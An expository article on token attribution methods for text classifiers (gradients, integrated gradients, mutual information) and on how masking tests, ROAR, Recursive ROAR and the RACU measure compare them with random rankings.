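# Gradient, integrated-gradient and mutual-information token scores compared with random rankings in text models

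## The three kinds of score and the test against random rankings

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a language model, a neural network that classifies or writes text. These methods give each piece of the input a score, and a high score is meant to indicate that the output depends heavily on that piece. The scores might show that a classifier of film reviews relies on the adjectives or, more worryingly, on the director's name. Nobody has an independent record of what the model relied on, so the scores can't be checked directly, however convincing they look as coloured highlights over a text. Researchers commonly check them by hiding the highest-scored pieces from the model, hiding the same number of randomly chosen pieces instead, and comparing which does more damage.

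Researchers have compared gradient, integrated-gradient and mutual-information scores with random rankings. The first two are calculated from the model's gradients, so they require access to the model. Mutual information comes from information theory, and some scores called mutual information are calculated without a model.

### From text to numbers

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, but other words are split into several. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "_sp" and "ending". (Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods.) A token's score may therefore apply to only part of a word.

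The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. Every later step works on these lists. The model finally computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. A classifier of film reviews has two logits, one for "positive" and one for "negative", while a model that writes text has one for every token in its vocabulary.

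An attribution explains a single output number, which the user has to choose. For a classifier, it is normally the logit or the probability of the predicted class. For a model that writes text, there are more options. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, explain the logit of the next token at every step of the answer. Captum can instead explain the log probability of a whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. The choice of output can change even the sign of a score. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and scored parts of the prompt against the hobbies that followed. The city's name scored +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking.

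The chosen output is $f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole input. A token attribution is a list of numbers, one per token, meant to describe the model rather than the language. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who built the *ERASER* benchmark from seven text datasets, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Highlighted words are plausible if people find them a good reason for the answer, and faithful if the model relied on them. Everything below concerns faithfulness.

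### Gradient, and input times gradient

The gradient of $f$ contains a slope for each number in the input, which is the rate at which $f$ changes as that number changes. A token enters the model as many numbers, so it has many slopes, but ranking tokens requires one score for each.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, start from the one-hot encoding of token $t$, a list $\mathbf{x}_t$ as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. (Multiplying this list by the embedding table is the same thing as looking the token up.) That gives one slope per vocabulary entry $v$, and the $L_2$ norm reduces them to one number:

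$$\text{gradient score}_t=\left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} f(\mathbf{x})\right\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,v}}\right)^2}$$

The gradient score is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Captum instead takes the slopes at the embedding and combines them across its dimensions. The two versions may rank the tokens differently because the embedding table stretches some directions more than others.

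A norm is never negative, so the gradient score is an absolute score: it keeps the size of an effect and loses its direction. Input times gradient keeps the direction. Multiply each entry of the one-hot list by its slope, and all the products vanish except the one at the token's own place. With a little algebra, what survives is the dot product of the token's embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$ with the slopes at that embedding:

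$$\text{input times gradient}_t=\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} f(\mathbf{x})$$

A signed score is positive for a token that supports the output and negative for a token that opposes it. Ranking tokens by signed or absolute score changes which ones a test masks. Suppose a model classifies a review as "positive" despite the word "dull". A ranking by signed score puts "dull" at the bottom, while a ranking by absolute score may put it near the top. Masking "dull" would then make the model more confident in "positive", so an accurate score would look like a bad one.

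### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores use slopes at the input itself, and those can miss the point entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one variable:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The output rises linearly from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient score is 0, and input times gradient is $2\times 0=0$. Yet raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it can occur even when the function is not perfectly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), uses $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where the output has risen by 0.993 since $x=0$ but the slope is only 0.034. Similarly, a text classifier might already be certain after six positive adjectives, so that a small change to any one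 of them would not change its output.

Integrated gradients (IG) is Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy. Choose a reference input $\mathbf{x}'$, an "empty" input that stands for the absence of any signal. Walk in a straight line from the reference input to the real one, average the slopes met on the way, and multiply by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x})=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

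Here $i$ indexes the numbers in the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. In the example with reference 0, the path is $x=2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. IG therefore gives the single input variable a score of $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which is the whole change in the output.

That the answer comes out at exactly 1 is no accident. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at the point $\alpha$ along the path. By the chain rule its slope is $g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$. Hence

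$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x})=f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$$

Integrated-gradient scores always add up to the change in output from the reference input to the real one, a property called completeness. The gradient score lacks this property, and input times gradient has it only when $f$ is linear.

In practice nobody solves the integral. One takes $k$ evenly spaced points on the path and averages the slopes there:

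$$\text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x})\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{x}'+\tfrac{j}{k}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five points the example gives 0.8, and with twenty-five it gives 0.96. With one point the formula uses only the slope at the input, and for a reference of zero it reduces to input times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference, and raising $k$ if they do not. Madsen and colleagues use 50 points, so IG takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. The usual justification for the extra computation is that IG is more faithful, which a masking test can examine.

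Completeness fixes the total of the IG scores but not how that total is divided among the tokens, so it does not determine their ranking. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From the reference $(0,0)$, IG gives each variable ½. From the reference $(1,0)$, it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, but they measure changes from different references.

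For text, the usual reference input replaces every embedding with a zero vector, which is not the embedding of any real token. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. The argument is plausible, but the tendency is not guaranteed to hold in a particular model. Experiments with large language models have tried other reference inputs, such as mask tokens.

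### Mutual information

Mutual information belongs to a different tradition and involves no slopes. It measures how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before $X$ is known, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a witness reports the toss and is right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain after the report, so the report provides about 0.53 bits of information. A witness who guesses provides 0 bits, while one who is always wrong provides the full bit, because the report can be reversed. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it shows that two things are related but not in which direction.

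The definition leaves open which two variables to compare, and in work on text models the phrase covers at least three different scores:

- **A word against a label.** Take a dataset of labelled texts and count how much the presence of a word tells about the label.
- **The input against a noised internal state.** Add noise to the numbers inside the model and measure how much information about the input still gets through. In one such method, which Sarpong and Commey describe, an optimiser adds as much noise as it can at each location without spoiling the prediction. The places that tolerate little noise are the ones that matter.
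- **An internal state against the answer.** Measure how much the numbers inside the model, at some point in its computation, reveal about the correct or final answer.

The word-label score needs only the dataset, while the two scores that use an internal state require a model. A result about one of these scores is therefore almost no evidence about the others, and a phrase like "mutual information beat random" means little unless the reader knows which two variables were used.

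### The test, step by step

Madsen and colleagues work with a simple criterion. If the information in a token is truly important to the model, then removing it should hurt performance more than removing random information does. As a procedure:

1. Score every token in a text and sort the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Mask the top share, say 10%, by putting an uninformative mask token in place of each. (Some researchers delete the tokens. Masking preserves the length of the text, which can itself be a clue.)
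3. Run the model on the damaged text and record how well it does, either as its accuracy over a test set or as the probability it still gives to its original answer.
4. Mask the same number of tokens in a random order, record the result, and repeat with fresh random orders.
5. Compare the two results, then go back and do it all again at 20%, 30% and so on.

A masking curve plots performance against the share of masked tokens. A faithful ranking's curve should lie below the curve for a random ranking. Madsen and colleagues retrain the model at every masking step and summarize the gap between the two curves as one number, RACU (relative area between curves).

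Much of the work that leaves the model as it is uses two measures from DeYoung and colleagues. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the set of top-scored tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model sees those tokens alone. Say a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.40 without the top tokens and to 0.90 with nothing but the top tokens. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, since a high comprehensiveness and a *low* sufficiency favour the ranking. Either can be negative, if the damage makes the model more confident.

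One still has to decide how many tokens go into $r$. DeYoung and colleagues average over several sizes, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. With $r_k$ for the tokens up to size $k$, and $|\mathcal B|$ for the number of sizes, the averaged comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\Big(m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r_k)_j\Big)$$

and sufficiency follows the same pattern. Practice varies. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50% in steps of ten. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction flips instead of measuring how far the probability falls. Its sufficiency is the share of cases in which the prediction survives, so there a high value is the good one, and anyone comparing numbers across papers has to watch for that.

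DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by simple gradients and, for comparison, by random scores averaged over 10 runs. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and lower sufficiency is better. On film reviews, the gradient ranking did clearly better on both comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.058 for random) and sufficiency (0.112 against 0.330). On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against sources, the gradient did better on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but worse on sufficiency (0.136 against 0.122). Across all seven datasets, the gradient beat random every time on comprehensiveness but only four times on sufficiency. Some of these gaps are tiny. On one dataset of common-sense questions, the two sufficiency values differ by 0.002, which I would treat as a tie.

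The random tokens must match the scored ones in number, which is easy to get wrong. Huang and Chan examine a softer version of the test, which keeps or drops each token at random, using the token's score as its probability of being kept. A method with higher scores on average then keeps more of the text, which improves its sufficiency whether or not it has found the right tokens. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

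### Why random, and which "baseline"

Scores need a random control because nobody knows the true explanation of a real model's prediction on real text, so the scores can't be compared with it. Human judgement is a poor substitute. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives an example from image recognition, in which a network read the answer off a patch hidden in the corner of each picture. A crude edge detector that ignored the network altogether gave the more sensible-looking explanation.

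The size of the drop doesn't mean much by itself. A comprehensiveness of 0.14 could be high for a model that tolerates missing words and low for one whose predictions change sharply when any word is removed. Removing the same number of tokens in a random order measures this sensitivity, because the order contains no information about the model. Any larger drop that a method achieves must therefore come from its choice of tokens. Averaging over several random orders guards against a lucky draw.

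Random *search* is a much tougher control than a random ranking. It tries many random sets of tokens on the model and keeps the set that scores best, so it uses the model's output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave each method the same computing budget on six text datasets. Only a search method of their own consistently beat random search. IG did not, though it could still beat a random ranking comfortably.

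Papers use "baseline" for both IG's reference input and the random ranking. The reference input is part of the IG calculation, so changing it changes the scores, whereas the random ranking is used only after the scores are complete. Huang and Chan's paper has a "zero baseline" (an input of all zeros), a "random baseline" and a set of "baseline" methods for comparison. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for the token that replaces a deleted one.

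### Masked text is strange text

A review with half its words masked is out-of-distribution for an ordinary classifier, meaning that it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The model's output on it may reflect the strangeness of the text as much as the loss of the words. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple case, in which a classifier is trained on the sentiment of single words and its predictions are explained by masking the word. The model then sees only a mask token, which never occurred in its training data. Its output on that token depends largely on its random initial weights and on settings that its designers chose for other reasons, and the explanation of every word relies on this arbitrary output.

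Hase and colleagues argue that a score obtained by replacing tokens doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, as people expect it to, because the model had no data on such inputs to learn from. The more common objection is that performance may have fallen because the text was odd rather than because information was missing. Hase and colleagues find this too weak because, for one particular trained model, replacing the tokens is unambiguously what changed the prediction. Their own argument seems better, and it applies to the test as much as to the scores.

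Comparing a method with a random ranking cancels out any harm caused by the number of mask tokens, since both texts contain equally many, but not harm that depends on where the masks are. A method that happens to pick the positions where a mask token most disrupts the model will beat the random ranking without having found the evidence behind the original prediction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a definition that has two conditions. Scores must predict the effects of changes to the input within some tolerance, and the changes must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. Gradients fail the first condition because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and masking is a large one. Masking the input of an ordinary model fails the second because the model wasn't trained on masked text. IG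 is open to the same objection, since the points along its path are blends of real embeddings and zeros that no text produces.

There are several ways to make the masked text less strange. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing words with natural alternatives, such as one city's name with another's. Hase and colleagues add a randomly masked copy of each text to the training data, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The most thorough method, which also takes the most computation, is to mask the whole dataset and train a new model on the remaining text.

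## Masking and retraining text classifiers

Retraining a model after masking its inputs began with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every picture with an average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on the altered pictures. It still classified 63.53% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 76.68% for the same network trained and tested on whole pictures.

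Without retraining, a network trained on whole pictures got 0.5% of the damaged ones right. The damaged pictures contained enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so most of the drop came from their unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

### Images: worse than random

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Score every pixel of every picture in the training set and the test set, replace the highest-scored share, train new networks on the result, and measure their accuracy. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels on three datasets and trained five networks each time. A good ranking is one that leaves the new networks with *low* accuracy. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels gone:

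| Dataset | Whole pictures | Random | Gradient | IG | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68 | 63.53 | 66.75 | 68.20 | 11.09 |
| Food 101 (dishes) | 84.54 | 68.37 | 78.36 | 80.87 | 8.34 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 66.65 | 38.12 | 56.08 | 60.30 | 12.40 |

Removing random pixels reduced accuracy more than removing the pixels that the gradient or IG ranked highest, on all three datasets and at all five levels of removal. Even a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-finding formula that doesn't use the network, did better than both with 90% of the pixels removed. IG here started from a black image and used 25 points on the path. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeats the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and reports a similar result. With IG, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were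 gone.

Gradients do contain some information about which pixels are important. SmoothGrad-Squared, the last column of the table, also uses gradients. It adds random noise to a picture 15 times, computes the gradient each time, squares the results and averages them. Averaging without squaring gave rankings worse than random, while squaring without averaging gave rankings slightly better than random. Squaring scores ranks pixels in the same order as taking their absolute values. The plain gradient and IG therefore did worse than random partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which left pixels with large negative slopes unmasked.

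Text has its own redundancy, which turned out to be the main obstacle to using ROAR on it. Text might still behave differently from images, because one adjective can settle the sentiment of a sentence, whereas neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, so a random tenth of them is enough to classify an image.

### Redundant words and the recursive test

Madsen and colleagues, who adapted ROAR to text, illustrate the obstacle with a review that calls a film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked" it. If a classifier relies only on "great", a faithful attribution ranks that word first, and ROAR masks it. The retrained classifier then learns the sentiment from "really liked" and performs as well as before, even though the attribution was right. In plain ROAR, a performance curve at or above the random one is therefore inconclusive, while a curve below it is good evidence that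 the ranking is faithful.

Hooker and colleagues had seen this coming. Their appendix discusses very simple models that use one of two interchangeable inputs and ignore the other, and the remedy it gives is to recompute the scores after every retraining. They thought that deep networks did not need the remedy, and their experiments were too large for it anyway. Madsen and colleagues made it the centre of their method, Recursive ROAR:

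1. Train a classifier on the full texts and use it to score every token.
2. Mask the top 10% of the tokens in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Score the surviving tokens with the *new* classifier, mask a further 10%, and retrain.
5. Continue until nothing is left to mask.

In the example, the second classifier was trained without "great" in this review, so it has to use "really liked". A faithful attribution now gives those words high scores, the next step masks them, and performance finally falls. The published code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Measuring if attention is explanation with ROAR* catalogues, takes the scores for the 30% step from the classifier trained at 20%, whereas plain ROAR takes them from the classifier trained on whole texts.

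To check that the recursion works, Madsen and colleagues turned to an artificial problem in which they knew the informative inputs. Hooker and colleagues had built it for plain ROAR. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

The hidden number $z$ determines the label $y$. Only the first four entries of the vector $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$ in different amounts, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is noise particular to each feature. The best possible ranking removes the four informative features first, and the worst removes them last.

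This is a small example of the redundancy problem. After 13 removals under the worst ranking, one informative feature is gone, but performance holds up because the other three also contain $z$. The doctoral thesis *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024), which includes these experiments, plots the results for a linear model whose weights serve as the importance scores. The Recursive ROAR curve coincides with the curve for the true ranking.

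The check is reassuring but easy, and its "true" ranking lists the features that carry information about the label, which are not quite the same as the features that the model uses. The 12 "uninformative" features still contain the shared noise $\eta$, so a linear model can subtract that noise from the other four by giving the 12 non-zero weights, and it then depends on them. The difference hardly matters in a problem this small, but it could in a real text classifier.

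### RACU, one number for two curves

Recursive ROAR produces a masking curve for every combination of method, dataset and model, and a page of curves is hard to compare. Madsen and colleagues summarize each one as the relative area between curves, RACU. (The abstract of the published version calls it ABC, for "area between curves".) Let $x_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, out of $I$ steps. Let $b_i$ be the performance under random masking and $p_i$ the performance when the attribution chooses the tokens. Then

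$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1}\tfrac12(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1}\tfrac12(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

The top is the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve. The bottom is the area between the random curve and a horizontal line at $b_I$, the performance with everything masked. That is the area an ideal ranking would cover if it sent performance straight to the floor. Take these invented figures:

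| Share masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Attribution | 90 | 65 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Random minus attribution | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Random minus floor | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each strip between two columns is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the values at its two ends. The numerator is $0.25\times(7.5+15+12.5+5)=10$, and the denominator is $0.25\times(35+25+15+5)=20$. RACU is therefore $10/20$, or 50%. A ranking that matches chance scores 0, and one that leaves more performance than chance scores below 0.

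In practice, no ranking can score 100%. The two curves start from the same point when nothing is masked, so even a ranking that reaches the floor at the first step loses part of the first strip. Such a ranking would score 75% with the random figures above, and at most 90% with steps of 10% and a random curve that falls in a straight line.

RACU also allows a rough comparison with the image results. A network that sees only blank pictures should get about 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With that as the floor, RACU is about −3% for the gradient, −4% for IG and 36% for the gradient version of SmoothGrad-Squared, based on the accuracies that Hooker and colleagues report. They used plain ROAR, so the values for the gradient and IG may be too low.

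### Eight datasets and two kinds of model

Madsen and colleagues ran the test on eight classification tasks that earlier researchers had used in a long argument about attention weights. These weights control how much each token contributes at a given point in many language models, and people often read them as an explanation. Two of the tasks involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences in SST and whole reviews in IMDB. Two use hospital notes, one about anaemia and one about diabetes. In SNLI, the model has to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The last three, bAbI-1 to bAbI-3, use very short machine-written stories about people moving around and carrying things, each with a question that requires one, two or three facts from the story.

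Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on each task. The BiLSTM-attention model ("LSTM" below) reads the text word by word in both directions, then combines the results using attention weights. It learns the task from the training texts. RoBERTa-base is a much larger network, with 125 million parameters, that had already been trained to predict masked words in a large amount of text, and they only fine-tuned it for each task. That earlier training included mask tokens, but not texts made up mostly of masks.

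The experiments compared attention, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients with random masking. The first version of the paper, from 2021, also included a ranking by word-label mutual information. Every curve is an average over five random seeds with a 95% confidence interval. Several seeds are needed because training twice on identical data gives slightly different classifiers, and one lucky run could easily move a curve as much as a weak attribution would.

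The classifiers at 0% and 100% masking are the same for every ranking, so each ranking needs only nine retrainings of its own. The three gradient-based scores and the random ranking therefore require 38 classifiers per seed, including the two shared ones. Across five seeds, eight tasks and two kinds of model, the total is 3,040 classifiers.

### The same score wins and loses

Some of the most telling RACU values, in per cent, are these:

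| Task | Model | Attribution | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | Gradient | 3.1 |
| IMDB | LSTM | IG | 32.5 |
| SNLI | LSTM | IG | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | IG | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | RoBERTa | IG | −27.9 |

On SNLI, IG does worse than random with one classifier but very well with RoBERTa, even though the texts, labels and IG formula are the same. When the task changes to bAbI-3, IG with RoBERTa drops to −27.9. In the published abstract, Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, contrary to earlier evaluations in computer vision and in the debate about attention. The 2021 abstract mentioned only the task.

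On long film reviews with the LSTM, the plain gradient barely beat random, while IG covered about a third of the possible area. Saturation may explain the difference, since a long review contains many words that support the same label. But IG satisfies completeness on every task and for both kinds of model, yet its RACU ranges from −27.9 to 56.7.

Anyone using one of these scores therefore can't rely on a good result from a different classifier, or from the same classifier on different data.

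### Why SNLI stops near 70%

The SNLI scores need careful interpretation because models do much better than guessing even when the premise is completely masked. Each example pairs a premise, which describes a photograph, with a hypothesis about it, and the label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Madsen and colleagues mask only the premise. With all of it masked, the LSTM still reached 67% and RoBERTa 71%, while guessing the most common label is right about a third of the time.

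*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had already found the cause. Paid writers produced three hypotheses for every premise: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the false ones, they often used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For the possible ones, they often added a purpose or a reason. For the true ones, they often replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped words from the premise, so true hypotheses tend to be short. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis gets 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

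Larger models do a little better from the hypothesis alone. BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, reaches 72% in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). So the classifiers of Madsen and colleagues did about as well as a model can without the premise, and masking the premise had worked as intended.

When the performance floor is high, RACU's denominator is small, so small differences between curves can produce large scores. Suppose the LSTM's performance under random masking falls in a straight line from 80% to 67%. The denominator is then only 6.5 points, and IG's RACU of −13.9 means that its curve lies on average 0.9 points above the random one. If RoBERTa's performance falls from 90% to 71%, IG's RACU of 56.7 means that its curve lies on average 5.4 points below the random one. The starting values are made up, but they suggest that IG did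 slightly worse than random on the LSTM and better than random on RoBERTa by a wider margin. The reversal is still a reason not to generalize, but "worse than random" exaggerates a gap of about one point.

The floor also limits what the SNLI result can show. The test measures only which words of the premise are worth masking. Both kinds of classifier can get most examples right without the premise, so much of what they rely on is probably in the hypothesis, which the test never masks.

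### Class leakage

Negative values are strange in any case, because a useless attribution should do about as well as chance. Hooker and colleagues' signed rankings are one reason it might do worse. Retraining is another, because the choice of tokens to mask can itself reveal the correct label, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage.

Their thought experiment uses an attribution method that gives the word "and", which has no sentiment, a high score in positive reviews and a low score in negative ones. ROAR then masks "and" in the positive reviews and leaves it in the negative ones, so a classifier trained on these texts soon learns to associate an unmasked "and" with negative reviews. As an invented example, suppose that half of the reviews are positive, all of them contain "and", and the word is masked in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. A classifier that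 uses only the presence of "and" will be right 90% of the time, which may be better than the original classifier did on the full texts.

The example is artificial, but signed scores can produce the same effect naturally. A review might call the acting "great" and the plot "dull". If its label is "positive" and the scores explain that label, "great" supports the label and is masked, leaving "dull". If the label is "negative", "dull" is masked instead. A classifier retrained on such masked reviews does best to predict "positive" when a mixed review still contains "dull".

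For a classifier with two classes, one can see exactly which scores have this problem. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\nabla p_{\text{neg}}=\nabla(1-p_{\text{pos}})=-\nabla p_{\text{pos}}$$

The two gradients have the same norm, so the gradient score ranks the tokens identically whichever class it explains. Input times gradient and IG change sign when the class changes, which reverses a ranking by signed score. With logits instead of probabilities, this symmetry is only approximate. If the label determines the direction of the ranking, the masks reveal the label. Taking absolute values removes this leak but not every possible one, as the case of "and" shows. Explaining the predicted class instead of the correct one doesn't help much, because a good classifier's predictions are nearly always correct.

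The bAbI stories look especially vulnerable because the answer to a question such as "Where is the football?" is one of a handful of places, most of them named in the story. If an attribution correctly singles out the answer's name, that name is masked, and the retrained classifier can learn to predict whichever place is missing. This may partly explain IG's −27.9 on bAbI-3, in which case the low value would reflect IG's success in identifying the answer.

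The same problem may affect the results on images. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the positions of the missing pixels give a retrained network additional cues, and a result from Hooker and colleagues is a reason to take this seriously. They used ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, to remove 90% of the pixels from the Food 101 pictures. New networks still reached 83.14% accuracy, only 1.4 points below the accuracy on whole pictures. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, accuracy was 68.37%. Part of the difference must be due to the signed ranking, which spares strongly negative pixels, since these probably lie on the dish as well. The shape of the removed area could account for some of the rest.

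Random masking can't leak the label, because it chooses tokens without using it. Leakage can therefore only raise an attribution's curve and lower its RACU, so a clearly positive value, like 56.7 for IG on SNLI, remains valid despite any leakage. A negative value is ambiguous, because it could come from a bad ranking or from a good one that leaked the label. Comparisons between methods are ambiguous too, since a signed score might have a lower RACU than the gradient score simply because it leaks more.

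### What integrated gradients cost

In the abstract of the 2021 version, Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation for IG was rarely justified. At 50 points, IG takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

Recursive ROAR multiplies the computation needed for scoring because it scores the whole dataset nine times per seed. With five seeds, every text needs 45 gradients for the gradient score and 2,250 for IG. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, so one kind of model needs roughly 26 million gradients for the gradient score and 1.3 billion for IG. Retraining takes much less computation than scoring with IG. One round of training over a dataset takes about as much computation as one gradient per text, and fine-tuning a model like RoBERTa usually takes ten rounds or fewer. Scoring the dataset once with IG takes as much computation as 50 rounds.

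Explaining one prediction with 50 gradients takes little computation, however, and a graphics processor can compute many of them at once. The case against IG therefore has to rest on its rankings, where the evidence is mixed. The difference between 32.5 and 3.1 on IMDB with the LSTM would justify a good deal of computation, but on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, IG's ranking did worse than chance and so was not worth computing. "Rarely justified" seems too sweeping as a rule. It would be fairer to recommend the plain gradient until a test on the model in question shows that IG does better.

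### A test of the architecture

Retraining makes masked inputs familiar to the classifier, but the classifier being tested is then no longer the one that produced the original explanation. Madsen and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their method. By the 50% step, the scores come from a classifier trained on texts with 40% of their tokens masked, and the performance comes from yet another classifier. The result describes how well an attribution method works for a kind of model on a given dataset. It does not show whether the explanations of a particular deployed classifier are accurate.

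Hooker and colleagues had anticipated the objection for plain ROAR. They replied that if accuracy drops after some inputs are removed, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable when the drop is large, but it fails when the original model relies on unusual inputs. Suppose a deployed classifier of film reviews relies on the director's name, although the adjectives would have worked just as well. People want attributions to reveal this kind of reliance, and a faithful attribution ranks the name first. But if the name is masked and the classifier retrained, the new classifier uses the adjectives and loses no accuracy. Recursive ROAR will mask the adjectives in the next round, so performance eventually falls, but the test doesn't reward the attribution for having found the name. An unfaithful attribution that ranked the adjectives first would do no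 worse at that step, and might do better.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, draws the general conclusion that ROAR indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset, because its results come from a series of retrained models. Averaging over five seeds makes the results reflect any single model even less. If one training run produces a classifier that relies on "great" and another produces one that relies on "liked", the average obscures that difference.

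The test is also impractical for very large models, which nobody can retrain thousands of times. Steps of 10% are too coarse for long texts, since the first step on a 300-token review masks 30 tokens, more than anyone would read as an explanation. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary test that masks one token at a time, up to ten, though ten tokens may be too few to show whether a ranking is good on a long text.

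A later paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), objects to retraining on information-theoretic grounds. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead describes a model that is trained only once, with masked text included, so that the classifier being tested is the one in use. In the thesis, Madsen still holds that faithfulness depends on the model and task by default, but reports that it became consistent once training included random masking, with the attribution methods, datasets and base model unchanged.

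If retraining mostly measures how well a ranking identifies the useful words in a dataset, a ranking computed without the model could also do well.

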